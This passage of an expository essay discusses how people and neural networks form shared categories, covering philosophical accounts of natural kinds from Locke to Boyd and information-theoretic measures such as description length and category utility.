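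People can also have different clusters in mind. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court ruled that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes. A tomato is a clear example of both a botanist's fruit and a cook's vegetable, rather than a borderline case of either, so examining tomatoes more closely would not have settled the question. The court had to decide which classification the law used, and it chose the ordinary one over the botanical one.

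Disagreements about a category's edge cases do little harm as long as those cases are rare. Suppose two people agree about birds except for penguins and ostriches, which come up in one of every 200 conversations they have about birds. They will understand each other in the other 199. If one of them used "bird" to mean aeroplanes, nearly every conversation would go wrong, and they would soon find out why. So the more harmful misunderstandings are easier to notice, while disagreements about edge cases can last for years.

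Asking for typical examples is a quick way to tell the two apart. If one person's typical "football" is round and the other's is pointed, they mean different things. But the test can fail when one category contains the other. The birdwatcher and the runway manager described earlier might both offer a gull as a typical bird, so they would also have to ask about ostriches.

People can also agree about what they are looking at while using different words for it. *Naming in a multilingual context* reports how speakers of Kannada, a language of southern India, named 663 pictures. On average, about 91% of the answers referred to the intended thing, but only 71% of people used its most common name. Some pictures had as many as seven correct names. The 91% is slightly too high because the researchers had already removed six pictures that nobody named correctly, including a burglar alarm and a tumble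 dryer. Still, a listener who doesn't know a speaker's word for something will often have the category.

### Whether neural networks converge

Researchers can also compare neural networks with each other, and they can control how the networks are trained. A network turns each picture or piece of text into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and similar items usually get similar lists. If two networks learned the same categories, items that get similar lists in one should also get similar lists in the other.

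In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks were converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". Among 78 vision models, they found that those that performed well on many tasks were more alike than those that performed badly. They also gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and checked whether a picture's nearest neighbours matched those of its caption. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. If we compare the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, a score of 0.16 means that on average 1.6 of the ten were the same, against about 0.1 by chance.

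Huh and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for convergence, but it assumes that every kind of observation preserves all the information about the world. Captions leave out most of that information, and the researchers found that longer captions agreed better with the pictures. They acknowledged that people often try to build systems that resemble humans, which could itself make the systems alike.

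Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later questioned the measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They showed that some similarity scores rise with the length of the lists of numbers being compared, even when the lists are unrelated. Networks with more layers also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures and captions no longer corresponded, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data would usually give.

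They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured across the whole arrangement of items, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by agreement about nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks increasingly agree about which items are neighbours but not about the distances between them. Agreement about neighbours might be enough for shared categories, since two people can both group dogs together without agreeing how different a dog is from a teacup. But *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons of local and global similarity changed both the scale and what they compared, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

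Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried to translate one text model's representations into another's without knowing which ones corresponded. They trained a translator on a million passages from one model and a million different passages from the other. The main requirements were that translated representations look statistically like the second model's own, that translating there and back return the original, and that the relations between passages stay the same. For new passages, the translation was closer to the correct representation than to any of the other 8,191 between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the models. Some models with the same underlying design matched almost perfectly without any translation, but models with different designs almost never did.

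Like Harnad's cryptologist, the translator had only patterns to work with, so its success shows that the models arrange passages in very similar ways. But both sets of passages came from one collection of questions and answers, so they covered the same topics in similar proportions. When Jha and colleagues tested translators on medical records, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100%. It ranged from 0% to 72% when one model was CLIP, which learned from images as well as text.

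Networks may also be alike because people design them in similar ways. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models scored 0.864 for similarity before training and 0.612 afterwards. It attributes the remaining similarity to shared design and data. But Gröger and colleagues found this type of measure unreliable without correction, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

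*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes the claim that networks converge on the statistics of their observations from the claim that they recover the structure of reality, and argues that the evidence doesn't yet support the second. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise accepts that different models' representations align but argues that there is no good reason for the Platonic interpretation.

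The agreement between pictures and captions is probably the best evidence for that interpretation, because some of the vision models learned without any text. However, people chose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions. Dogs may form a distinct cluster in a network partly because people like to take pictures of them. A better test would compare networks trained on data that people hadn't selected in this way, such as footage from cameras left running in random places and recordings from sensors unlike human eyes and ears.

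## Why no finite definition exhausts a natural kind

Two people who agree on which animals are dogs still don't know everything that dogs have in common. Even vets, who know more than most people, are still learning. A few words can lead a listener to the category of dogs, but no finite definition can state everything true of its members.

Many philosophers have denied that a finite definition can exhaust a natural kind. A natural kind is a category whose members share many characteristics because of how the world is, not how people sort it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) notes that people appeal to such kinds to justify scientific inferences.

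The denial can mean either of two things. One is that no finite list states everything true of a kind's members. The other is that some kinds have no necessary and sufficient conditions for membership. Four examples show that these claims are independent:

| Category | Is there an exact test for membership? | Do members have much else in common? |
|---|---|---|
| Things that weigh over 25 kilograms | Yes | No |
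| Gold | Yes, having 79 protons in each atom | Yes |
| White things | No, because white shades into cream and grey | No |
| Robins | No, because other birds evolved into robins gradually | Yes |

### Locke on gold

The claim about lists goes back at least to John Locke's *Of the Names of Substances*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). Locke distinguished gold's nominal essence from its real essence. The nominal essence is the idea people attach to the word, such as a yellow, heavy body that melts, bends under a hammer and survives fire. The real essence is the arrangement of gold's invisible parts, which gives it those qualities and all its others. Locke compared people who know only the nominal essence to a countryman at the Strasbourg clock who sees the hand move and hears the bell but knows nothing of the wheels inside.

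Locke imagined that one of Adam's children finds something glittering in the mountains and brings it home to Adam, who notices that it is hard, bright yellow and very heavy, and names it "zahab". Adam beats it with flints and finds that it bends without breaking. Later he learns that it melts and that fire doesn't consume it. He has as much reason to include these properties in his idea of zahab as he had to include its weight, and the same is true of every property that anyone discovers later. Locke concluded that an idea formed this way will always be inadequate, because the properties are "endless".

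Adam also coins the word "kinneah" for a husband's suspicion that his wife is unfaithful. He thinks this suspicion is making Lamech miserable, but Lamech is miserable because he has killed a man. The mistake doesn't affect the word, because Adam put the idea together himself and it contains everything he meant it to contain. With zahab, he was trying to match something that already existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Real Essence*, Locke thought nominal and real essences coincide in mathematics and morality, which is why he believed a science of both was possible.

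Locke saw that if every discovery about gold were added to the meaning of "gold", two people who had discovered different properties would mean different things by the word. He thought people avoided this by letting "gold" stand for whatever has the right hidden constitution. But he considered this useless, because nobody knew what that constitution was, so nobody could tell which lumps had it.

### Kant and Mill on inquiry without an end

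Immanuel Kant similarly argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that nobody can define gold. He set a very high standard for definitions. Nunez quotes his view that to define something is to exhibit its "exhaustive concept". One person may know that gold doesn't rust while another doesn't, and new observations keep adding some properties to the concept and removing others. Kant concluded that people can only explicate the concept, by which he meant spelling out some of what they currently think about gold.

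Kant also doubted that a definition of such a concept would be much use. Someone who wants to know about water does experiments that go beyond what the word means. The few characteristics attached to the word only indicate which stuff to experiment on. This point is close to Yudkowsky's comparison of definitions to treasure maps.

Neither argument explains why gold differs from categories that people soon finish investigating. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill tried to explain the difference by observing that white things have nothing in common except whiteness and whatever follows from it, while a hundred generations of inquiry had not uncovered all the common properties of animals, plants, sulphur or phosphorus. He called categories of this second sort Kinds. Human beings are a Kind because physiologists keep learning more about them, but Christians are not, since they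 share only a belief and its causes and effects.

Magnus (2015), in *John Stuart Mill on Taxonomy and Natural Kinds*, explains that Mill needed Kinds to make sense of how we generalise from samples. A chemist who heats some phosphorus and sees it catch fire expects other phosphorus to do the same. The chemist recognises the other samples by only a few characteristics, so the prediction depends on all the samples sharing many more. By contrast, we learn almost nothing about how other white things will behave by heating one.

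M. H. Towry objected in 1887 that people make the categories "white things" and "horses" in the same way, by grouping things that are alike, though horses are alike in several respects rather than one. Magnus, defending Mill, replies that if the world contained no difference between real and arbitrary groups, we could learn as much about "phosphorus or sandwiches" from a sample of phosphorus as we could about phosphorus.

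The reply rebuts the claim that all categories are equally arbitrary, but not Towry's further objection that the difference is one of degree. People with red hair, for instance, tend to have pale skin that burns easily, so they have more in common than white things do, but much less than horses do.

### From identifying a category to knowing about it

Put together, these observations give the following argument:

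1. A definition has only to distinguish its category from the others the listener has, which takes about 13 bits if there are 10,000 of them.
2. Once the listener has the right category, people can examine its members in new ways, for example by heating them or dissolving them.
3. If the category is a natural kind, what they find in a few members will usually be true of the rest.
4. Many of these findings don't follow from the definition, so someone who knew only the definition could not have predicted them.
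5. People can go on devising new examinations, so there will always be findings that the definition omits.

Adding the findings to the definition wouldn't help, because the new definition would be out of date after the next experiment and harder to use. A jeweller can teach an apprentice to recognise gold without first teaching him which acids dissolve it.

Discoveries can also remove a property from a definition. Mill gave the example of acids, which chemists once defined partly by their oxygen content. Then they analysed muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid, and found only hydrogen and chlorine. They dropped oxygen from the definition and kept calling the substance an acid. Chemists had been able to use the word to identify a group of substances to investigate, even though part of its definition was false.

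Mill recognised that most people expect a definition only to guide them to the right things. By that standard, he wrote, "featherless biped" is a correct definition of man, and so is "an animal who cooks his food". He seems not to have worried that a plucked fowl also fits the first. He regarded such phrases as descriptions because they identify people by features that are not part of what "man" means.

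### "Atomic number 79"

Modern chemistry seems to provide a counterexample to this line of thought. Gold's atomic number, the number of protons in each of its atoms, is 79. Every atom with 79 protons is gold, and no other atom is. Chemists now know the real essence that Locke said we didn't know, so they may seem to have defined gold completely.

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how such a formula can define a word that people used for thousands of years without knowing the formula. In lectures in 1970, Kripke argued that people fix the reference of "gold" through samples, so the word applies to whatever substance most of the samples are made of. Characteristics such as yellowness only help people find the samples, much as a description first picked out the man called "Jack the Ripper".

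Kripke imagined discovering that gold is really blue and only looks yellow because of an optical illusion, caused by a peculiarity of the atmosphere where people mine it. Newspapers would report that gold was blue, not that it didn't exist. So being yellow isn't necessary for being gold. Nor is it sufficient, even combined with gold's other familiar characteristics, because another substance could look and feel the same but have a different structure.

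Kripke disagreed with Kant, who gave "gold is a yellow metal" as an example of something we know merely by having the concept. *Why Gold is Necessarily a Yellow Metal* (2011) quotes Kripke's doubts beside an Oxford English Dictionary entry that still describes gold as yellow. The dictionary's editors have good reason to mention the colour whether or not Kripke is right, because a reader looking for gold can see that something is yellow but can't count its protons.

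Putnam's best-known example, from *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), is a planet called Twin Earth. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water but is a different compound, which Putnam calls XYZ. A visitor from Earth might call it water at first but would withdraw the word after analysing it. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, so a person on each could have had exactly the same description in mind, but Putnam thought their words already referred to different liquids. He also pointed out that most people can't tell gold from a good imitation and rely on experts who can.

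Kripke and Putnam thus defended the practice that Locke had called useless. People can use "gold" for whatever shares the hidden structure of their samples and leave later chemists to discover that structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would count a description of that structure as a real definition, which people discover by investigating the thing itself, whereas they discover a nominal definition by investigating how a word is used. "H2O" is a real definition of "water" in this sense, but not a synonym for it.

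But a formula can settle which things are gold without stating what gold is like. "Atomic number 79" contains nothing about colour or melting point. Nor could anyone guess these from the elements on either side of gold in the periodic table:

| Element | Atomic number | Colour | Melting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 78 | Silvery white | 1,768 °C |
| Gold | 79 | Yellow | 1,064 °C |
| Mercury | 80 | Silvery | −39 °C |

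A person who knew only that gold comes between platinum and mercury in the periodic table would probably expect it to be silvery. The formula therefore shows that gold has necessary and sufficient conditions, but it doesn't show that any list can state everything true of gold.

### Whether gold's properties follow from its structure

The properties in the table largely follow from the atomic number and the laws of physics, so a defender of the formula can reply that the table proves little. For example, some of gold's electrons move at a considerable fraction of the speed of light, which changes their energies enough for the metal to absorb blue light and look yellow. Calculations that ignore this relativistic effect give gold a colour more like silver's.

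The reply causes a problem for Mill, who required that the properties of a Kind not be derivable from one another. He accepted that a class was not a Kind if a few primary differences accounted for all the others. Gold would then have stopped being a Kind when physicists explained its properties in this way.

In a dictionary entry on the word "kind", Charles Sanders Peirce objected that scientists hope eventually to explain every property they study, so by Mill's criterion each success would remove another Kind. Peirce proposed a more modest test, which counts a class as real if its members share, besides the characteristic that defines it, at least one other that is unique to them and of lasting interest. Gold passes this test however well physicists understand it. But since one extra characteristic is enough, many other classes will pass, including some that Mill would have rejected.

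Fabian Franklin and Christine Ladd Franklin suggested in 1888 that Mill was wrong to treat a Kind as a regularity with no explanation. Magnus reports their view that something must connect either the properties or the objects. The properties of sodium probably all follow from its molecular constitution. The members of a biological species instead share a common origin, which may show itself in an unlimited number of ways.

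Mill should therefore have dropped the requirement that a Kind's properties be underivable. That doesn't mean "atomic number 79" exhausts gold. Deriving gold's colour from its atomic number also requires quantum mechanics and relativity, which come from the physicist's world-model rather than the definition. As with "feathered flying things", the person applying the definition supplies most of the information.

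Even the atomic number and the laws of physics together don't determine all of gold's properties, because some depend on the size of the sample and the number of neutrons in each atom. Very small particles of gold turn glass ruby red and melt at lower temperatures than a bar does, and a single atom has no melting point. Atoms with gold's atomic number can also have different numbers of neutrons. Ordinary gold atoms have 118 and are stable, but if we make gold with 119, half of it turns into mercury in less than three days.

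If a physicist specified all of these things, the answers to further questions about gold would follow, but somebody would still have to work them out. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but people who know the rules perfectly still don't know the answer. Metallurgists can also always ask about another alloy of gold or another temperature.

### The objection from a finite world

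If the world contains finitely many objects in finitely many possible arrangements, though, gold seems to have only finitely many properties, and a long enough list could include them all.

Whether this is so depends on what we count as a property. Suppose a world contains ten objects, three of them gold, and every way of picking out some, all or none of the objects counts as a property. There are then 2^10 = 1,024 properties. A property that all the gold objects share must apply to those three and may or may not apply to each of the other seven, so there are 2^7 = 128 of these. This number is finite, but any other three objects in this world also share exactly 128 properties, even if they are as different as a sandwich, a candle and a shoe.

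Satosi Watanabe proved a general result of this sort in the 1960s, which he called the theorem of the ugly duckling. If every logically possible property counts equally, any two different objects have as many properties in common as any other two, so an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. Allowing infinitely many properties doesn't help pick out natural kinds either, because white things also share infinitely many. For example, every white thing is either less than a mile wide or at least a mile wide, and the same is true for two miles, three miles, and so on.

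Mill's contrast between phosphorus and white things makes more sense as a claim about learning, because it can't rest on the number of properties alone. When people find a new property in a few samples of phosphorus, they can usually rely on finding it in the rest, and they can't expect to run out of new properties to find.

This version doesn't require an infinite world. Mill claimed only that we could never exhaust the properties, so we might as well treat them as infinite. A bird's DNA contains about a billion bases, each of four possible types, so writing it out without compression takes 2 billion bits, about 150 million times the 13 bits needed to pick out birds. In a finite world, some enormous text might state everything true of robins, including their DNA, but nobody could use it as a definition. So we should read "finite" in the usual slogan as "short enough for people to state".

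### Whewell's types

Robins also illustrate the other claim, that some kinds have no necessary and sufficient conditions. William Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian and philosopher of science, defended a version of it before Mill. He held that a natural class has no boundary line and is determined by a type at its centre. The type is a member that has the characteristics of the class to an outstanding degree, such as a typical species in a family of plants. Other species belong to the family because they resemble its type more than that of any other family.

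Whewell didn't think this made the classes arbitrary. According to Magnus, he expected a natural arrangement of plants to reveal how plants are constructed. *Essentialism and natural kinds* argues that taxonomists have always worked with types of this sort, and that Mill's account shifted attention from biology to the physical sciences. It is easier to find an exact test for phosphorus than for a family of plants.

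Mill disagreed. In a passage that *mill on kinds and types* reproduces, he wrote that botanists put a plant in the buttercup species *Ranunculus acris* because it has certain characters, not because it resembles a "model-buttercup". They choose these characters as signs that the plants might have common parents, and a list of them is the definition. He thought an "impassable barrier" separated one Kind from another, so every plant was definitely on one side or the other.

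Mill's mention of common parentage weakens his case. Suppose a botanist grows seeds from an ordinary buttercup, and a mutation leaves one seedling without a character on the list. She will still call it a buttercup. The listed characters are useful because they normally indicate a plant's ancestry, so when they conflict with what she knows about that ancestry, she has good reason to disregard them.

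Ancestry doesn't provide a sharp boundary between humans and non-humans either. In *Minute Logic* (1902), Peirce imagined lining up all the forms through which our ancestors passed in becoming human. He argued that we would need further considerations to decide where the name "human" first applied, if we could decide at all. Each parent and child in the series would be about as alike as parents and children are today. A zoologist can draw a boundary for convenience, but it will put a mother and her child in different categories.

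### Waismann's open texture

Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher associated with the Vienna Circle, argued that a word with no doubtful cases now may have some later. His paper *Verifiability* (1945) describes a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Our rules for using the word "cat" don't settle whether this creature is one. Waismann called this feature of words "open texture" and distinguished it from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because some actual shades are neither clearly pink nor clearly not. People may apply "gold" without hesitation, but nobody has laid down what to say in every conceivable case.

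Waismann asked what chemists would say about a substance that passed all their tests for gold but also gave off a new kind of radiation. They could add a rule about radiation, but they couldn't add rules about everything else that might turn up. Waismann traced this to the incompleteness of descriptions. He could describe the size of his own hand, its colour, its tissues and the chemistry of its bones, and there would always be more to add. If we can't foresee everything that may turn out to be true of gold, we can't decide in advance which discoveries would disqualify a sample.

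Something similar happened in the early twentieth century, when chemists discovered isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight. Until then, they had treated atomic weight as one of an element's most important characteristics. They could have given each isotope its own place among the elements, but chose to classify by the charge of the nucleus, which is the atomic number. This was sensible, because isotopes of the same element usually behave almost identically in chemical reactions. One exception is water made with the heavy isotope of hydrogen, which is still H2O but harms many living things in large amounts.

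The philosopher Joseph LaPorte has argued from such cases that scientists partly decide what a word for a kind will apply to, rather than simply discovering what it applied to all along. Kripke and Putnam's account requires the samples to share one hidden structure, but samples share structures at several levels. Putnam himself discussed another difficult case, the word "jade". Jewellers use it for two minerals with different compositions, so the samples have no single structure for chemists to discover. Locke was therefore partly right that people draw the boundaries, even for substances with precise formulas.

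### Boyd on what holds a species together

Atomic number defines gold, but no stretch of DNA defines robins in the same way. A mutation can change any part of a robin's DNA, and if the chick survives, it will still be a robin. Even if a biologist found a sequence that every living robin has and no other bird does, the next chick to hatch could lack it.

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that natural kinds consist of properties that causes hold together. He called them homeostatic property clusters, by analogy with the processes that keep a body's temperature steady. A member needs enough of the properties, but no single one is necessary or sufficient. In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991), Boyd was replying to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who had identified a long tradition of linking natural kinds to reliable generalisation. On Boyd's account,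 generalisations about a kind are reliable because the same causes operate throughout it.

In the case of European robins, several causes keep the properties together:

- Robins breed with other robins, so a useful gene that appears in one bird can spread through the population, while genes from other species rarely get in.
- The genes work together as a chick develops, and a change that greatly alters one part of the body often damages others.
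- Robins live in similar places and eat similar food. A bird whose beak is too thick for catching insects will probably leave fewer young.

These causes don't always produce every typical trait. Occasionally a robin hatches with white feathers, but it is still a robin because the same causes produced the rest of it.

Mill thought of causes as events that come before other events, so he could not give a causal explanation of the properties that exist simultaneously in a Kind's members. The Franklins improved on this by appealing to common origin, and Boyd added the processes that keep working after the species has formed. Boyd's account also explains why species can change. If part of a population becomes isolated on an island, interbreeding no longer ties it to the rest, and the two groups may slowly form separate clusters.

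Critics have pointed out that members of one species can differ enormously. A caterpillar looks far more like the caterpillars of other species than like the butterfly it will become. Boyd's defenders can include conditional properties in the cluster, such as having a certain wing pattern as an adult, but this makes it less clear which properties a member must share. Descent creates another difficulty. If birds exactly like robins evolved independently on another planet, the same sorts of causes would hold their properties together, yet many biologists would deny that they were robins. Those biologists consider common ancestry necessary for being a robin, but this condition doesn't determine which ancestor was the first robin.

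Boyd's clusters do not account for every natural kind either. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, so no mechanism is needed to keep gold atoms close to an average. Magnus thinks this is an objection only to using Boyd's account to define what a natural kind is. The account is more plausible as an explanation of what holds many natural kinds together.

In *No Grist for Mill on Natural Kinds*, Magnus argues that Kripke and Putnam did not clearly engage with what remained of Mill's tradition. They were mainly asking what words refer to, while Mill was asking what makes generalisation possible. The views of Mill, Kripke, Putnam and Boyd may therefore not be stages of a single improving theory. The difference also helps explain why "atomic number 79" can be a good answer to what "gold" refers to but a poor answer to Mill's question.

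### How a cluster can be exact while its edge is vague

People can study robins even if nobody can say exactly which creatures are robins, because they can describe a cluster precisely without being able to classify everything near its edge.

Suppose that two species of small bird live in a wood in equal numbers. Their wing lengths follow bell curves, one with an average of 70 millimetres and the other with an average of 80. Both have a standard deviation of 3 millimetres, so about two thirds of the birds in each species are within 3 millimetres of its average. If we know only a bird's wing length, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it belongs to the shorter-winged species:

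| Wing length (mm) | Probability of the shorter-winged species |
|---|---|
| 70 | 99.6% |
| 73 | 90% |
| 74 | 75% |
| 75 | 50% |
| 76 | 25% |
| 80 | 0.4% |

A bird with 75-millimetre wings is equally likely to belong to either group. About 7% of the birds have wings between 74 and 76 millimetres long, and for these the odds favour one group over the other by at most about three to one.

Suppose that ornithologists measure 1,000 birds of each species. They will know each average to within about 0.1 millimetres, and with 100,000 birds of each, to within about 0.01. They can describe the clusters as exactly as they like by measuring more birds, but the bird with 75-millimetre wings is still just as hard to classify. Its classification is uncertain because the clusters overlap, not because the ornithologists know too little about the clusters.

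Measuring more characteristics helps with this bird. If we divide the birds at 75 millimetres, we put about 4.8% of them in the wrong species. If three more characteristics separate the species equally well, and all four are independent of one another within each species, combining them reduces the errors to about 0.04%. This is one reason a natural kind can have a fairly clear boundary even though no single characteristic defines it. Measuring more characteristics doesn't help with hybrids or with Peirce's line of ancestors, which may be intermediate in every characteristic we measure.

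The precision also depends on assumptions. Someone has to choose to measure wings, decide when a young bird is old enough to count, and assume that wing lengths follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true. The averages therefore describe the birds only approximately, even though they describe the model exactly. However, ornithologists can test the model on birds they haven't yet measured and correct it if its predictions are wrong, which they couldn't do if the clusters were only a convention.

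Defining the shorter-winged species as "birds with wings under 75 millimetres" would remove the vagueness, but it would also discard information. A bird with 74.9-millimetre wings would count as a member just as a bird with 70-millimetre wings would, although the first has a nearly even chance of belonging to the species and the second almost certainly does.

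## How a category shortens descriptions and improves predictions

Ornithologists who know a bird's species can guess many of its features without measuring them. They can also describe the bird briefly by naming its species and mentioning anything unusual. Both are possible because birds' features are correlated. We can use a small invented example to calculate how much a category improves predictions and shortens descriptions.

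### Describing shells

Suppose a beach has two equally common kinds of shell, A and B. A collector records eight yes-or-no features of each shell, such as whether it is ridged, striped or pointed. The two kinds have opposite typical values, so if A shells are typically ridged, B shells are typically smooth. Given a shell's kind, each feature matches that kind's typical value with probability 0.9, independently of the others.

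The collector wants to send a friend a list of the shells in as few bits as possible. Each of the eight features, such as being ridged or striped, appears in half of the shells, so without categories each feature takes 1 bit and each shell takes 8.

With categories, the collector uses 1 bit to give the shell's kind and then reports only exceptions to the typical pattern. An efficient code uses log₂(1/p) bits for something that has probability p. A feature that matches the pattern therefore takes log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, and an exception takes log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.32. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per feature, which makes 3.75 bits for all eight. The collector can't send a fraction of a bit for one feature, but a code for a long list of shells can come very close to this average. Each shell now takes 1 + 3.75 = 4.75 bits, which is 3.25 fewer than without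 categories.

The category shortens most descriptions. About 43% of the shells are typical in all eight respects and take only 2.2 bits each. The category lengthens the descriptions of the shells with two or more exceptions, which make up about 19% of the total. A shell with two exceptions, for example, takes about 8.6 bits, which is more than listing its features would take. The savings on ordinary shells are large enough that the average description is still shorter.

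The friend also has to know what A and B shells are typically like. The two patterns take 16 bits in total, 8 each, but the collector only has to send them once. Using the categories saves 16.2 bits over five shells, which is slightly more than the patterns take. For a thousand shells, the whole message takes about 4,770 bits instead of 8,000. If the friend already has both categories, like the listener who hears "feathered flying things", the collector doesn't need to send the patterns.

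Other labels help less:

| Label sent with each shell | Bits for the label | Bits for the features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Its kind, A or B | 1 | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| Whether it is ridged | 1 | 4.76 | 5.76 |
| The result of a coin toss | 1 | 8 | 9 |

If the collector tosses a coin for each shell and writes down "heads" or "tails", the friend learns nothing about the shell, so the label wastes a bit. Sorting the shells by whether they are ridged works much better, because ridges are evidence of a shell's kind and so of its other features. Sorting them by kind works better still, because some A shells are smooth and some B shells are ridged.

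The saving also depends on how many features differ between the kinds. Knowing a shell's kind saves about 0.53 bits on each feature, so if the kinds differed in only one feature, the label would use more bits than it saved. With two features, it would save slightly more than it used. Mill's category of white things also fails to shorten descriptions. If half of the objects in a collection are white, the label "white" takes one bit and saves only the one bit needed to say whether the object is white.

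### Predicting features

Now suppose that the friend picks up a shell in the dark and feels ridges. Without knowing about the two kinds, the friend would guess correctly whether it was striped only half the time. A friend who knows that A shells are typically ridged and striped, and B shells are typically smooth and plain, should guess that it is striped. The guess is right if the shell is an A with both features typical of its kind, or a B with neither feature typical of its kind. The probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

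If the friend also learns that the shell is pointed, as A shells typically are, the odds that it is an A shell rise from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, and the guess about stripes is right 89% of the time. Further clues can't raise this above 90%, because even a shell known to be an A has a 10% chance of being plain. Two features that suggest the same kind are thus nearly as informative as a label, but two that conflict cancel out and return the friend's chance of guessing correctly to 50%.

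Prediction and compression depend on the same probabilities. A feature that the friend can predict with probability 0.9 usually needs only a small fraction of a bit, while one with probability 0.5 always needs a whole bit. A category that doesn't help the friend predict features therefore doesn't shorten descriptions. Goldstone and colleagues describe a category containing peaches, llamas, telephone answering machines and Ringo Starr. Knowing that something belongs to this category tells us almost nothing else about it, which is presumably why nobody has the category.

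### Category utility

The psychologists Mark Gluck and James Corter proposed a measure of how much categories improve guesses. They introduced it in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories* (1985) and developed it further in *Explaining Basic Categories* (Corter and Gluck, 1992). For a set of categories, the formula for category utility is:

CU = Σ P(c) Σ [P(f | c)² − P(f)²]

The first sum is over the categories c, and the second is over every possible value f of every feature. P(c) is the proportion of objects in the category, P(f) is how common the value is overall, and P(f | c) is how common it is within the category.

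The squares come from assuming that people guess each outcome about as often as it occurs, as they tend to do in experiments, instead of always choosing the most likely one. Someone who does this guesses a value with probability P(f), and that value is correct with probability P(f), so the probability of guessing that value and being right is P(f) × P(f).

For the shells, the probability of guessing a feature correctly is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if we don't know the kind and 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 if we do. The improvement is 0.32 per feature, or 2.56 for all eight, so a guesser who knows the kind gets 6.56 features right on average instead of 4. A guesser who always chose the kind's typical value would average 7.2. Gluck and Corter report that assuming a different guessing strategy makes little difference to which categories score highest.

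Each kind contributes half of the 2.56, because each contains half of the shells. Dividing the total by the number of categories gives an average of 1.28. In 1987 the computer scientist Douglas Fisher used this average in Cobweb, a program that sorts objects into categories as it encounters them. Without the division, the finest possible categories would always score highest, because a category whose members are identical allows perfect guesses.

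Gluck and Corter also defined a version in bits, which measures the reduction in uncertainty instead of the probability of a correct guess. For a single feature, this is the mutual information between the feature and the shell's kind, about 0.53 bits. The values for all eight features add up to 4.25 bits. Subtracting the 1 bit needed to state the label leaves 3.25 bits, the same saving we found earlier.

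A feature common to everything doesn't add to a category's score. Corter and Gluck use tabloid newspapers as an example. Suppose a third of newspapers are tabloids, and 90% of tabloids have a picture on the cover, compared with 60% of all newspapers. Pictures then contribute 0.33 × (0.9² − 0.6²), or about 0.15. Every newspaper in the example uses black ink, so ink contributes nothing. Similarly, the category of birds would be useless for describing the contents of an aviary, because everything in it is a bird.

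### Why people say "chair"

A kitchen chair is also a chair and a piece of furniture, so a speaker has several categories to choose from. Most people who see a picture of one call it a chair. Psychologists call the level that people usually prefer the basic level. People also recognise objects fastest at this level, and children use basic-level names earlier than more general or more specific ones.

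In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch wrote that a system of categories should provide "maximum information with the least cognitive effort". This was hard to capture in a formula. One candidate was how reliably a feature indicates a category, but that always favours the most general category. Something with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird, since every bird is an animal. Another was how reliably a category indicates its features, but that usually favours the most specific category, because a robin is more likely to fly than a bird in general. Category utility combines the two, giving more weight to larger categories, but only if their members are still alike.

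Corter and Gluck tested category utility on lists of features that people had given for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. They also used the results of a 1982 experiment by Gregory Murphy and Edward Smith, in which people learned categories of imaginary tools. The table gives the average category utility at each level.

| Objects | Specific (e.g. Macintosh apple) | Basic (e.g. apple) | General (e.g. fruit) |
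|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0 |
| Furniture | 0.84 | 1.54 | 0 |
| Musical instruments | 0.71 | 1.37 | 0 |
| Imaginary tools | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The basic level has the highest score every time, but the zeros make the comparison in the first three rows too easy. Corter and Gluck compared each apple only with other fruit, so learning that it was a fruit couldn't improve anyone's guesses. They recognised this and added to each set an invented contrasting category with none of the same features. The basic level then scored highest for only five of the nine basic categories, instead of all nine. "Fruit" now scored higher than "apple", "peach" or "grapes". The invented categories probably made the general ones look too distinctive, since real fruit shares some features with other food. When Corter and Gluck let the contrasting category share two of fruit's features, "apple" and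 "peach" came out best again.

The imaginary tools are better evidence, because people couldn't have preferred the middle level for its short or familiar names. They took 678 milliseconds on average to confirm that a tool belonged to a middle-level category, compared with 723 for the specific categories and 879 for the general ones. Category utility correctly predicts that the middle level is fastest, but it gives the other two levels almost equal scores, even though people were much slower with the general categories.

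In an experiment by Joachim Hoffmann and Catharina Ziessler, people learned one of three hierarchies of drawings. The hierarchies differed in which drawings shared features, so that a different level would be basic in each. Category utility correctly predicted the basic level in two hierarchies and gave a tie in the third. The version by Gluck and Corter that also counts what people learn when an object is *not* in the category predicted it correctly in all three. Features alone can therefore make a level basic, even if word length and early learning also matter in everyday life.

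### How many categories to have

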